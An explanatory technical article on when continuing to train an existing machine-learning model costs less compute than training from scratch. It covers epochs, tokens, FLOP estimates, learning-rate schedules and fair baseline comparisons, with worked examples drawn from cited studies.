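# Training cost of model updates versus training from scratch: measuring when reuse of an existing model pays off

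## Updating a model and training one from scratch: the terms needed

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers as it works through examples. A model soon becomes outdated as new data arrive, users ask for abilities it lacks, or the developer can afford a bigger one. The developer can then produce a new version through an update, which continues training the existing model, or a from-scratch run, which starts again from random numbers.

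Suppose a team has trained an image classifier on one million labelled examples and then collects 300,000 more. It can continue training the existing model or train a new one from scratch on all 1.3 million. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, describe training from scratch as common practice, since companies are often unwilling to give up any accuracy, but call it wasteful because the existing model already handles the old data well. Some businesses face this choice every day. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, give the example of a social-media site that may receive millions of new items daily and needs to keep its recommendation and filtering models up to date.

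### One training step, worked through

A very small model can show what training does. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an amusement park that charges 2 euros to enter and 0.50 euros an hour. A model that predicts the price of a visit from its length needs two parameters, one to multiply the hours by and one to add, so its parameter count is two. Strictly speaking, only the multiplier is a weight, but researchers commonly call all the parameters "weights", which is fine here.

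Training from scratch begins with random initialisation, in which the computer sets each weight to a random number. If it picks 0.1 for the hourly charge and 0.3 for the entry fee, the model predicts 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.70 euros for a four-hour visit, when the true price is 4.00. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (4.00 − 0.70)² = 10.89.

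A training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases (here −26.4 for the hourly charge and −6.6 for the entry fee). It multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.364 and 0.366, the prediction rises to 1.82 euros and the loss falls to 4.74. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same step overshoots, raising the prediction to 11.92 euros and the loss to about 63.

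If the park raises its entry fee to 2.50, a model trained on the old prices predicts 4.00 for a visit that now costs 4.50, a loss of 0.25. The randomly initialized model has a loss of 14.44 on the same visit. A warm start is a training run that begins from trained weights. Its appeal is this lower initial loss, but a large neural network can lose that advantage as training continues.

### Batches, epochs and tokens

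A step normally uses a batch of several examples and averages their gradients. An epoch is one pass over a stated dataset. In Google's example, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 steps per epoch. The picture team, with batches of 100, needs 10,000 steps for an epoch over its old data, 3,000 for an epoch over the new data and 13,000 for an epoch over everything. "We updated for ten epochs" could therefore mean 30,000 steps over the new data or 130,000 over all of it, and a reader needs to know which dataset the team meant before comparing the figure with others.

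Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 on it, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

Developers of language models mostly report the amount of training in tokens, which a reader can check by multiplying the tokens per step by the number of steps. In a from-scratch run in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each step covered 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 1.05 million tokens, so 25,034 steps covered 26.25 billion. Step counts alone are much less useful because batch sizes differ. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models trained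 on the same data. The first phase took 3 million steps for one model and 1.5 million for the other, but both processed 6.3 trillion tokens because the second model's batches were twice as large.

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, puts its training data at 12.5 trillion tokens with the developer's own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion with each of the tokenizers used for comparison. Token counts are therefore comparable between a model and an update that keeps its tokenizer, but they may not be comparable with those from another developer's from-scratch run.

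### Compute

Steps and tokens don't account for the size of the model. Work is commonly measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The park model needs two FLOP for a prediction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also measures training compute in FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission takes 10²³ FLOP as the approximate amount needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

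In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The larger LLM-jp-4 model has 32.14 billion parameters but uses only 3.83 billion per token, because it sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model is "dense", so every token uses all 8.59 billion of its parameters. The larger model therefore probably does about half as much arithmetic per token, and ranking the two runs by total parameter count would reverse the order of their costs.

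### The learning-rate schedule

The park example used one learning rate for its only step. Real runs change the rate as they go, following a plan called a schedule, which matters a good deal to anyone who later wants to continue the run.

Most schedules start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In a linear warm-up of 300 steps to a peak of 0.001, the rate at step 150 is 0.0005. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that early gradients can be so unreliable that a large rate from the first step does damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical warm-up length of 1–5% of all steps for training a language model from scratch. The rate later falls again, which is called decay, because a rate large enough for fast early progress is usually too large for the model to settle precisely near the end.

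Two schedules for lowering the learning rate are common. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly from the end of warm-up to the last step. *OptiMer* (2026) uses one for a small update, training a 27-billion-parameter model on one billion more tokens in 2,000 steps. The rate peaks at 0.00004, is about 0.00002 halfway through (ignoring any warm-up), and ends at 1% of the peak. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule to train a 210-million-parameter model for 33,000 steps, with 300 steps of warm-up, a constant rate up to step 26,400, and a decline to zero over the last 6,600.

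A finished model is harder to update because its learning rate has normally decayed to its lowest value. If the peak rate was 0.001 and the final rate 0.00001, a step at the final rate moves the weights only a hundredth as far for the same gradient, so the model will be slow to learn anything new. The developer can raise the rate again, which is called re-warming, but the larger steps may undo some of the progress made during the decay. Dremov and colleagues note that a run resumed after a completed cosine schedule ends worse than a run whose schedule had the right length from the beginning, but that a developer can resume from any point in the constant phase without this penalty. A developer who expects to update a model therefore has a reason to keep a copy of the weights from before the decay.

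### What an update may change

The simplest update adds more data of the same kind. The team's 300,000 extra pictures show the same sorts of things as the first million. Ash and Adams reproduce this case by training a network on a random half of a picture collection and then on all of it.

A model has more to learn when an update adds new kinds of data. Verwimp and colleagues train a network on 70 of the 100 categories in a standard image dataset and then add the other 30, which the existing model cannot initially identify. In another test, the categories stay the same but the images change from a shopping site's product photographs to users' snapshots of the same products. Such updates can be very large. The developers of Kimi, a family of large language models, made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, which exceeds the 10.5 trillion used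 to train each LLM-jp-4 model in total.

If the developer wants a different model size, the old weights have to be converted to fit the new network before training can continue. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) examines models doubled in size by stacking, which repeats trained layers to turn a one-billion-parameter model into one with about two billion. *μpscaling small models* (2026) starts wide networks from narrower trained ones.

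Finally, an update may change the training objective. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a software engineering model whose update combined new data with a new objective. The team started with an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and first trained it on a data mix made up mostly of code, keeping much the same objective. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task, receives a score for the result, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The loss from the first stage and the score from the second are different quantities, so no single curve can show the progress of the whole update.

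### Why the cheaper route is not obvious

By a naive count, updating a model takes far less compute than retraining it from scratch. *MeMo* (2026) points out that the cost of retraining from scratch grows with all the data a developer has ever collected. Call the compute for one epoch over the original million pictures one unit, and suppose the team receives another 300,000 pictures every year. An epoch from scratch takes 1.3 units in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 4.0 in the tenth, for a total of 26.5 units over the ten years. That is almost nine times the 3 units needed for ten yearly epochs over the new pictures alone.

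That ratio assumes that the update can ignore the old pictures, which it usually can't because a network trained only on new data tends to forget what it knew. Developers therefore mix old training data back in, a technique called replay, which *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes as the standard guard against forgetting. If the team replays everything, an epoch of the update costs as much as an epoch from scratch, 1.3 units in the first year, so the update saves only if it needs fewer epochs. It may not need fewer, since trained weights can learn new material more slowly than random ones. The updated model may also end up less accurate than a fresh one, however long the team trains it. Finally, the first model in a series meant for updating can cost more than a one-off model.

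To interpret a claim that an update "saved 60%", a reader therefore needs to know how much compute the update used, what it was compared with, and who supplied the compute for the existing model. Suppose the picture team trained its existing model for 500,000 steps (50 epochs over the old data) and updated it for 260,000 (20 epochs over everything), then compares the update with a from-scratch run of 650,000 steps (50 epochs over everything). The network and batch size are the same throughout, so steps are a fair stand-in for compute. The update took 40% as many steps as the from-scratch run, a saving of 60%. But the from-scratch run may have already matched the updated model's accuracy at step 400,000, making the remaining steps unnecessary. The update took 65% as many steps as that shorter run. If the team also counts the existing model's training, the total is 760,000 steps, 17% more than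 the full from-scratch run.

Whether to count the cost of training the existing model depends partly on where the model came from. *μpscaling small models* treats this cost as sunk when a developer downloads the weights from a public repository, and also works out the case in which the developer bears all of it. Downloading is a realistic option for companies. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) describes how Thomson Reuters starts from a strong open-weight model, one whose weights others can download, and continues training it on its own data. A team in that position does not pay for the first 500,000 training steps.

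## Counting epochs, examples and compute in an update

A reader can work out how much compute an update used in four steps: find out which dataset each epoch covered, convert the epochs into examples or tokens processed, convert those into compute, and add the work that the usual compute formula leaves out. A mistake in the first step can make the result several times too high or too low.

### From epochs to examples

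Suppose a developer has 70,000 old examples and collects 30,000 new ones. Training for 100 epochs processes 10 million examples if each epoch covers the combined set, 3 million if it covers only the new data, and 4.5 million if it mixes the new data with 15,000 old examples. An update with fewer epochs can therefore process more examples than one with more epochs. For example, 20 epochs over the combined set process 2 million examples, while 50 epochs over the new data process 1.5 million.

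*A Practical Incremental Method to Train Deep CTR Models* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds of epoch. It covers work at Huawei on models that predict whether a user will click on an app or advertisement. In what the paper calls batch mode, the developer trains a new model from scratch on data from a fixed window of recent days. The paper's incremental method, IncCTR, trains the latest model on only the new day's data. The researchers tested it on public advertising data from Criteo, with a 7-day window, and on data from Huawei's app store, with a 30-day window. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 1 for a model that always ranks clicked items above unclicked ones and 0.5 for guessing.

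| | Criteo, batch | Criteo, IncCTR | Huawei, batch | Huawei, IncCTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average epochs | 9 | 1 | 8.67 | 1 |
| Days of data in an epoch | 7 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Days of data processed | 63 | 1 | 260 | 1 |
| Training time (seconds) | 16,347 | 258 | 45,856 | 167 |
| AUC | 0.7956 | 0.7982 | 0.8532 | 0.8527 |

Wang and colleagues report time savings of 60-fold and 270-fold. The days of data processed account for nearly all of the saving, while the epoch counts alone suggest only about ninefold. On Criteo, one pass over one day of data took about 259 seconds in batch mode and 258 in incremental mode, so IncCTR saved time by processing far fewer examples, not by training faster on each one. The saving would shrink with a shorter window or fewer epochs in batch mode. The times also exclude training the batch model that the series of updates started from.

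### Data that arrives in slices

A developer may update a model many times, adding a slice of data each time and keeping all the earlier slices. To compare the series with a single run over all the data, it helps to know how many epochs per stage add up to the same amount of training.

Let the full dataset have n examples in R equal slices, and let every stage last e epochs. Stage 1 covers one slice and processes e × n/R examples. Stage 2 covers two slices and processes twice as many, and so on until the last stage covers all R. The total is

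e × (n/R) × (1 + 2 + … + R) = e × n × (R + 1)/2.

A single run of e′ epochs over everything processes e′ × n examples. The two totals are equal when

e = 2e′/(R + 1).

With four slices and e′ = 100, each stage lasts 40 epochs. If the full dataset has 100,000 examples, the stages process 1, 2, 3 and 4 million examples, for a total of 10 million, the same as 100 epochs over the full dataset. But the model sees the oldest slice 160 times, the next two 120 and 80 times, and the newest only 40 times.

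When the slices are unequal, the developer adds up the examples in one epoch of each stage. If the first stage trains on 70,000 examples and the second on those plus 30,000 more, one epoch of each stage processes 70,000 + 100,000 = 170,000 examples. Training for 100 epochs on the full 100,000 examples therefore processes as many examples as about 59 epochs per stage (100 × 100,000/170,000).

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this conversion for a different purpose, removing a person's data from a trained model. Their method, SISA, divides the data among several separate models, trains each model slice by slice, and saves its weights before every new slice. When someone withdraws an example, the developer retrains from the weights saved before that example's slice. The paper gives the total over all stages as 2R/(R + 1) × e′ epochs, which is 160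 in the four-slice example, or 40 per stage, as above.

The conversion assumes that training time is proportional to the number of examples processed. Bourtoule and colleagues checked this on photographs of house numbers and on shopping records, and it held within measurement error. They also found that training in slices did not reduce accuracy on these two datasets, provided they adjusted the epochs in this way and trained until accuracy levelled off. In shorter runs, models trained in more slices did worse because they had spent much of the run on a small part of the data. Both tasks are fairly easy, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

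The equality holds for the series as a whole. The last update alone processes 4 million examples, so a team that reports only that stage could claim a 60% saving over the single run, even though the series saved nothing. But if the team needed a working model after every slice, the alternative was four from-scratch runs of 100 epochs each, which would have processed 25 million examples. Compared with those, the series saved 60%.

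### From tokens to compute

Counting examples is enough when both routes train the same network on the same kind of input. Otherwise the developer has to convert to FLOP. The usual formula for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 from the two passes of a training step. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, multiplies each weight by its input and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token. The backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradients. For each weight, it computes how the loss changes with the weight, which is used to adjust the weight, and how the loss changes with the weight's input, which is used to continue to the previous layer. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, so the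 backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight for each token, and the two passes together take 6. The weights are adjusted only once per batch, so this step adds very little compute per token.

The formula gives about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, which has 8.59 billion parameters and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. Updating it on another 100 billion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% as much.

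Estimates of training compute count a token every time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example, in an annex on estimating training compute, of a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens. The token count in the formula is therefore 10 trillion, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would give a figure 164 times too low.

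The same annex describes how to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, this gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This method is a useful check on the formula, but the two will rarely agree closely, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

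It matters which parameters are counted when a model is small. A language model has a table, called the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of the formula, leaves the table out. Peña and Herbold (2026) do the same in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*. They set a budget of 6.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, their estimate for training BERT large, an older language model. It has 303.4 million parameters without its embedding, and they assume it saw 3.3 billion tokens. The same budget is enough to train the smallest GPT-2 model on 11.8 billion tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 on only 144 million, so comparing models trained on the same number of tokens is fair only if the models are the same size. The same problem arises when a developer prunes a model.

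The formula does not apply directly to most image classifiers. A convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in an image, so the compute per image is much more than 6 FLOP per parameter. The developer has to count or measure the operations for one image and multiply by the number of images processed.

### Where the formula goes wrong

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. The larger LLM-jp-4 model uses 3.83 billion parameters per token, so training it on 10.5 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give a figure more than eight times too high.

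The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is too low for long contexts because it leaves out attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier tokens in its context. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, derives the missing term. For a context of S tokens in a model with L layers and width d (the number of values that represent a token inside the model), attention adds 6 × S × d × L FLOP per token. A standard transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so attention raises the estimate by a fraction S/(12d). With a width of 4,096, the increase is 8% for a context of 4,096 tokens and 267% for one of 131,072. An update that extends the context from the shorter length to the longer one therefore takes about 3.4 times as much compute per token as the original training.

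Some updates run a second model alongside the one in training, which adds compute. In distillation, the model in training learns to match the outputs of this second model, called the teacher. Some methods of preventing forgetting use the existing model in the same way, penalising the new version when its outputs drift from the old ones. The second model needs only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If it is the same size as the model in training, compute per token rises by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter. If it is four times as large, compute more than doubles, to 14 FLOP per parameter of the model in training. A developer can also run the teacher once and reuse its stored outputs in every epoch. Over ten epochs, a teacher of the same size then adds about 3% to training compute.

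Measured time may not be proportional to these numbers. On Criteo, an IncCTR update took 258 seconds without a teacher and 262 seconds with the previous day's model as the teacher, so arithmetic probably didn't limit the speed. Wang and colleagues list 265 seconds for an update that uses a batch-trained model as the teacher. That figure can't include training the teacher, because batch training took thousands of seconds.

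**Generated training data.** In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Suppose it generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. For each parameter and each token of answer length, generation takes 200 FLOP and training takes 60, so the formula covers less than a quarter of the work. The European Commission uses the same numbers in an example about synthetic data, and counts all 100 samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10. Generation can account for most of the compute in an update. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports energy use for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training after the main run used 17 times as much energy for the reasoning models as for the models that only follow instructions,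 mostly because of the text generated during reinforcement learning.

**Frozen layers.** A developer can freeze part of a network, leaving its weights unchanged while the rest learns. Each frozen weight still uses 2 FLOP in the forward pass, but it needs no gradient of its own, which saves 2 FLOP. If earlier layers contain trainable weights, the backward pass must still go through the frozen weights to reach them, which takes another 2 FLOP per frozen weight, for a total of 4. If everything earlier is frozen too, the backward pass can stop before it reaches the frozen weights, and the total is 2 FLOP per frozen weight.

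This explains a figure often cited for LoRA, a method that freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices throughout the network. LoRA updates only a tiny share of the parameters, but Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, citing researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, puts the method's compute at about 67% of full training, or 4 FLOP out of 6.

### Cheaper steps, dearer training: adding layers one group at a time

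Li, Fung and Huang (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Incremental Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether freezing layers, which reduces the compute per step, also reduces the total compute needed for training. They built up a 12-layer GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters in stages. In the four-stage version, they began with three layers and added three more at each later stage. They spent half of each stage training only the new layers, with the earlier ones frozen, and the other half training all the layers present. For comparison, they trained the complete network from the start for 10,000 steps.

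The compute estimate counts one unit for each layer a token passes through in the forward pass and one for each in the backward pass, so a token uses 24 units in the complete network.

| Stage | Layers present | Training new layers only | Training all layers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 + 3 = 15 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

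All eight half-stages have the same number of tokens, so the average is 12.75 units, or 53% of the compute used in ordinary training. After 10,000 steps, the staged model has enough compute budget left to train the complete network for 4,688 steps. Li and colleagues give the extra allowance as 5/8 × (1 − 1/S) × T tokens, where S is the number of stages and T is the number of tokens in ordinary training.

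The estimate assumes that the backward pass takes no more compute than the forward pass, which the paper acknowledges is inaccurate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the usual figure of twice the forward pass, which matches the 2 and 4 FLOP above. With that correction, the four-stage average is exactly half the compute of ordinary training, the general allowance is 2/3 × (1 − 1/S) × T, and the staged model gets 5,000 extra steps instead of 4,688.

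The extra 312 steps are unlikely to matter given the results. At the same compute as the ordinary model, the staged models (with 4, 8 and 12 stages) all had a higher loss and scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. The four-stage model caught up only after substantially more training. The study covers one small network trained from random weights, so it doesn't rule out freezing layers in an update to a model that already works well. It does show that to tell whether a method saves compute, a developer needs to count the steps it takes to reach the same loss as well as the compute per step.

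### What a repeated token is worth

Two training runs can use the same compute and still produce models that have learned different amounts, because a model learns less from a token it sees for the tenth time than from a new one. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained language models for various numbers of epochs and compared them with models that had seen each token once. For each run that repeated data, they worked out how much new text would have given the same loss.

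In one set of runs, each model trained for four epochs on a billion tokens, so it used the compute for four billion tokens, three billion of them repeated. For a model with 59 million parameters, each repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh token on average, so the run was as good as one on 3.43 billion fresh tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, each repeated token was worth 0.59 of a fresh one on average, making the run equivalent to one on 2.77 billion fresh tokens.

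The second epoch is nearly free of this penalty. Across the main experiments, a token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens drops to half after roughly

2.7 × (tokens processed/parameters)^0.24 epochs.

That is about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Model size makes little difference if this ratio stays the same. If the amount of text is fixed, however, a larger model has fewer tokens per parameter and should stop sooner. On the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion reached it after about 4.

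The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over successive epochs. Reshuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. An update that makes many passes over new data alone somewhat resembles repeating each portion in a row, while the slice schedule, which keeps returning to old data, is closer to spreading the repeats out. But this is an extrapolation, since all of these models started from random weights.

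The exact numbers should not be applied to other settings. The models were small, and the researchers trained them without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that limit overfitting. Weight decay is known to make repeating data less harmful. The type of text also mattered. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was noticeably worse than at its best, while one trained on books was not. The study also does not apply to image classifiers, which developers often train for many more epochs.

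### Costs outside the final run

Even a careful count of the final run can miss most of a project's compute. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and similar development work made up 82.2% of the compute behind Olmo 3, so the whole project used about 5.6 times as much compute as the remaining work. Earlier studies had put the development share at around 50%.

Some of these costs arise during the final run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, says that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This total includes repeated evaluations between stages and at least a day lost to instability in a reinforcement-learning run of about five days. A FLOP formula applied to the successful steps would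 omit both, as would the European Commission's method, which excludes evaluation, failed experiments and the training of teacher models. These exclusions are reasonable for a regulator interested in a model's capabilities, but the developer still pays for the excluded work.

Storage is usually a smaller expense. The developer has to keep the old data for replay or training from scratch, but not for an update on new data alone. A scheme like SISA also requires a saved copy of the weights for every slice. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the smaller LLM-jp-4 model takes about 17 gigabytes.

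Evaluation and hyperparameter search can shrink an update's compute saving or reverse it. Suppose training from scratch takes 100 units of compute and an update takes 40, a saving of 60%. If each new version also needs 20 units of evaluation, the totals are 120 and 60, and the saving falls to 50%. Hyperparameter search, the trial runs used to choose settings such as the learning rate, can have a much larger effect. If both routes need five full-length trials before the final run, the totals without evaluation are 600 and 240, and the saving is still 60%. But if a team already has good settings for training from scratch and needs five trials to find them for the update, the update takes 240 units and training from scratch takes 100. Shorter trials would narrow that gap, and later updates may be able to use the same settings.

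## Choosing a fair from-scratch run to compare with

The saving from reusing a model is measured relative to a from-scratch run, and a researcher has to decide how long that run lasts and how carefully to tune it. These decisions can shrink a large saving or eliminate it.

### Three ways to match the runs

Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning*, ask how much compute a method needs to reach a given quality, or what quality it can reach with a given amount of compute. The second question can be asked with or without counting the compute used to train the existing model.

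| What the runs share | What the from-scratch run gets | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | As much compute as it needs to match the other model | How much compute does the update save? |
| Equal second-stage budget | The same compute as the update alone | Given an existing model and a fixed budget, which route gives the better model? |
| Equal total budget | The compute of the update plus that of the existing model | Would one long from-scratch run have been a better use of everything spent? |

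The three questions have different answers in an experiment from *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018). The researchers trained an object detector on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs, starting either from random weights or from a network already trained to classify the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet. They measured average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and places its boxes more accurately.

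| Training steps on COCO | 180,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Warm start | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

With an equal second-stage budget of 180,000 steps, the warm start scores 3.5 points better. It is also ahead when the runs are matched on quality, because the from-scratch run needs between 270,000 and 360,000 steps to reach 40.3.

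A comparison at equal total compute has to include the pretraining. Pretraining covered 128 million images, against 2.9 million in 180,000 steps on COCO, but the ImageNet images were much smaller. The number of pixels processed is a rough measure of compute in this kind of network. Pretraining processed 6.4 trillion pixels and the 180,000 steps processed 3.1 trillion, for a total of 9.5 trillion. The longest from-scratch run processed 9.2 trillion and scored 41.3, compared with 40.3 for the warm start. Reuse is therefore the better choice if the ImageNet network is already available, but not if the developer has to train it for this one purpose.

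An equal-quality comparison sometimes gives only a lower bound on the speed-up. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) trains a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Starting from ImageNet weights, the classifier reached 86.13% accuracy on a 20-epoch schedule. From scratch, it reached 71.23% on the same schedule and 76.03% after 100 epochs, which took 4.9 times as long. The speed-up at 86.13% is therefore more than 4.9, but these runs don't show how much more. Part of the accuracy gap comes from extra data, because the from-scratch runs didn't use ImageNet.

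Ash and Adams found settings at which a warm-started network was as accurate as one trained from scratch, but training it then took about as long, so warm-starting saved almost no training time at equal accuracy.

Some studies fix the total training budget in advance. *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) allows 150 epochs for an image task and varies how many go to pretraining. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares pruned language models with from-scratch runs at both an equal second-stage budget and an equal total budget.

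### Speed-up as a ratio of first crossings

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines a speed-up as the resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the resource the new method needs. The resource can be tokens, steps, FLOP or seconds. Verwimp and colleagues use steps, and take their target from the from-scratch run. They write s(f, a) for the first training step at which model f reaches accuracy a on old and new data combined. If the from-scratch run achieves accuracy A, the speed-up of an update is

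L_r = s(from-scratch run, A) / s(update, r/100 × A).

L100 requires the update to match the from-scratch run's accuracy in full, and L99 requires 99% of it.

Suppose a from-scratch run achieves 70.0%. It passes 69.3% (99% of 70.0%) at step 27,000 and first reaches 70.0% at step 36,000. An update passes 69.3% at step 12,000 and 70.0% at step 15,000. L100 is 36,000/15,000 = 2.4, and L99 is 36,000/12,000 = 3.0.

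L99 overstates the update's speed-up because the update has to reach only 99% of the target, while the from-scratch run has to reach 100%. The from-scratch run has its own L99 of 36,000/27,000 = 1.33, a speed-up a developer could get just by stopping that run early. If both runs need to reach only 69.3%, the update's speed-up is 27,000/12,000 = 2.25. Verwimp and colleagues report the from-scratch run's L99, so readers can make this correction. In their main CIFAR-100 test it is also 1.33, and dividing by it lowers the best update's L99 from 5.73 to 4.3.

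Verwimp and colleagues keep the architecture and batch size fixed so that every step takes the same amount of compute. If the update in the example also ran a teacher of the same size, each of its steps would take a third more compute, and the speed-up of 2.4 in steps would be only 1.8 in compute. The measure also leaves out the compute used to train the existing model.

A first crossing can be a fluke, because accuracy fluctuates from one check to the next and the measure counts the first success even if the model later falls back below the target. Fluctuations shift the crossing more near the end of training, when the curve is nearly flat. If the update's accuracy is rising by 0.1 points per 1,000 steps, a chance gain of 0.3 points moves the crossing from step 15,000 to step 12,000 and raises L100 from 2.4 to 3.0. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) plots two runs of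 one image classifier whose error curves cross several times, even when each curve shows only the best result so far.

A sharp threshold also makes near misses look the same as large ones. In the CIFAR-100 test, an update with no special changes peaked at 65.26%. The from-scratch run reached 65.92%, 99% of which rounds to 65.26%. Going by these averages, the update missed the threshold by at most a hundredth of a point, but it still has no L99.

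Fisch and colleagues avoid choosing a target by measuring the area under the curve of the best loss so far, with the number of steps on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, steps 1 to 100 count as much as steps 100 to 10,000, so the score is biased towards early performance, where a warm start usually looks best. A fixed target seems better for someone who cares about the finished model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* recommends one close to the best known result. Since any target is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, it is better to set it before seeing the curves.

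### What a stronger baseline does to the result

A badly tuned from-scratch run helps the update twice, since it sets an easy target and takes a long time to reach it.

The main test in Verwimp and colleagues adds 30 CIFAR-100 categories to the original 70. Its plain from-scratch run lasts 39,100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. (This is given as 50 epochs in the paper, but at 128 images per batch it is 100 epochs over the 50,000 training images. The difference doesn't affect the speed-ups, which depend only on steps.) The best update changes the starting weights, the loss, the choice of examples and the schedule, and has an L100 of 5.32.

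The change to the loss is a regulariser, an extra term that penalises weights for moving far from their initial random values. It also raises from-scratch accuracy from 65.92% to 67.90%. When Verwimp and colleagues added this regulariser to the baseline and used the resulting higher accuracy as the new target, the best speed-up fell to 4.34.

We can use their numbers for a stricter test at the original target of 65.92%. The regularised from-scratch run reached that accuracy in 1.51 times fewer steps than the plain one. The update took 5.32 times fewer steps than the plain run, so it took about 3.5 times fewer than the regularised run (5.32/1.51).

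The length of the schedule matters even more. The best update used a schedule a quarter of the usual length. From-scratch training can't be shortened that far, and it reached only 63.74% with the same four changes. But a from-scratch run with a half-length schedule reached 67.14%, which is above the original target, and probably took no more than about 19,550 steps. If the plain run needed nearly all of its 39,100 steps to reach 65.92%, the update needed about 7,350, and the half-length run took at most 2.7 times as many steps as the update.

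So reuse is still faster on this dataset if training the existing model isn't counted, but a speed-up of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 is more accurate than 5.32. On four other image datasets, the best speed-ups were between 2.24 and 3.09. Those from-scratch baselines did not have the regulariser, so these speed-ups may be too high as well.

### What the from-scratch run is owed

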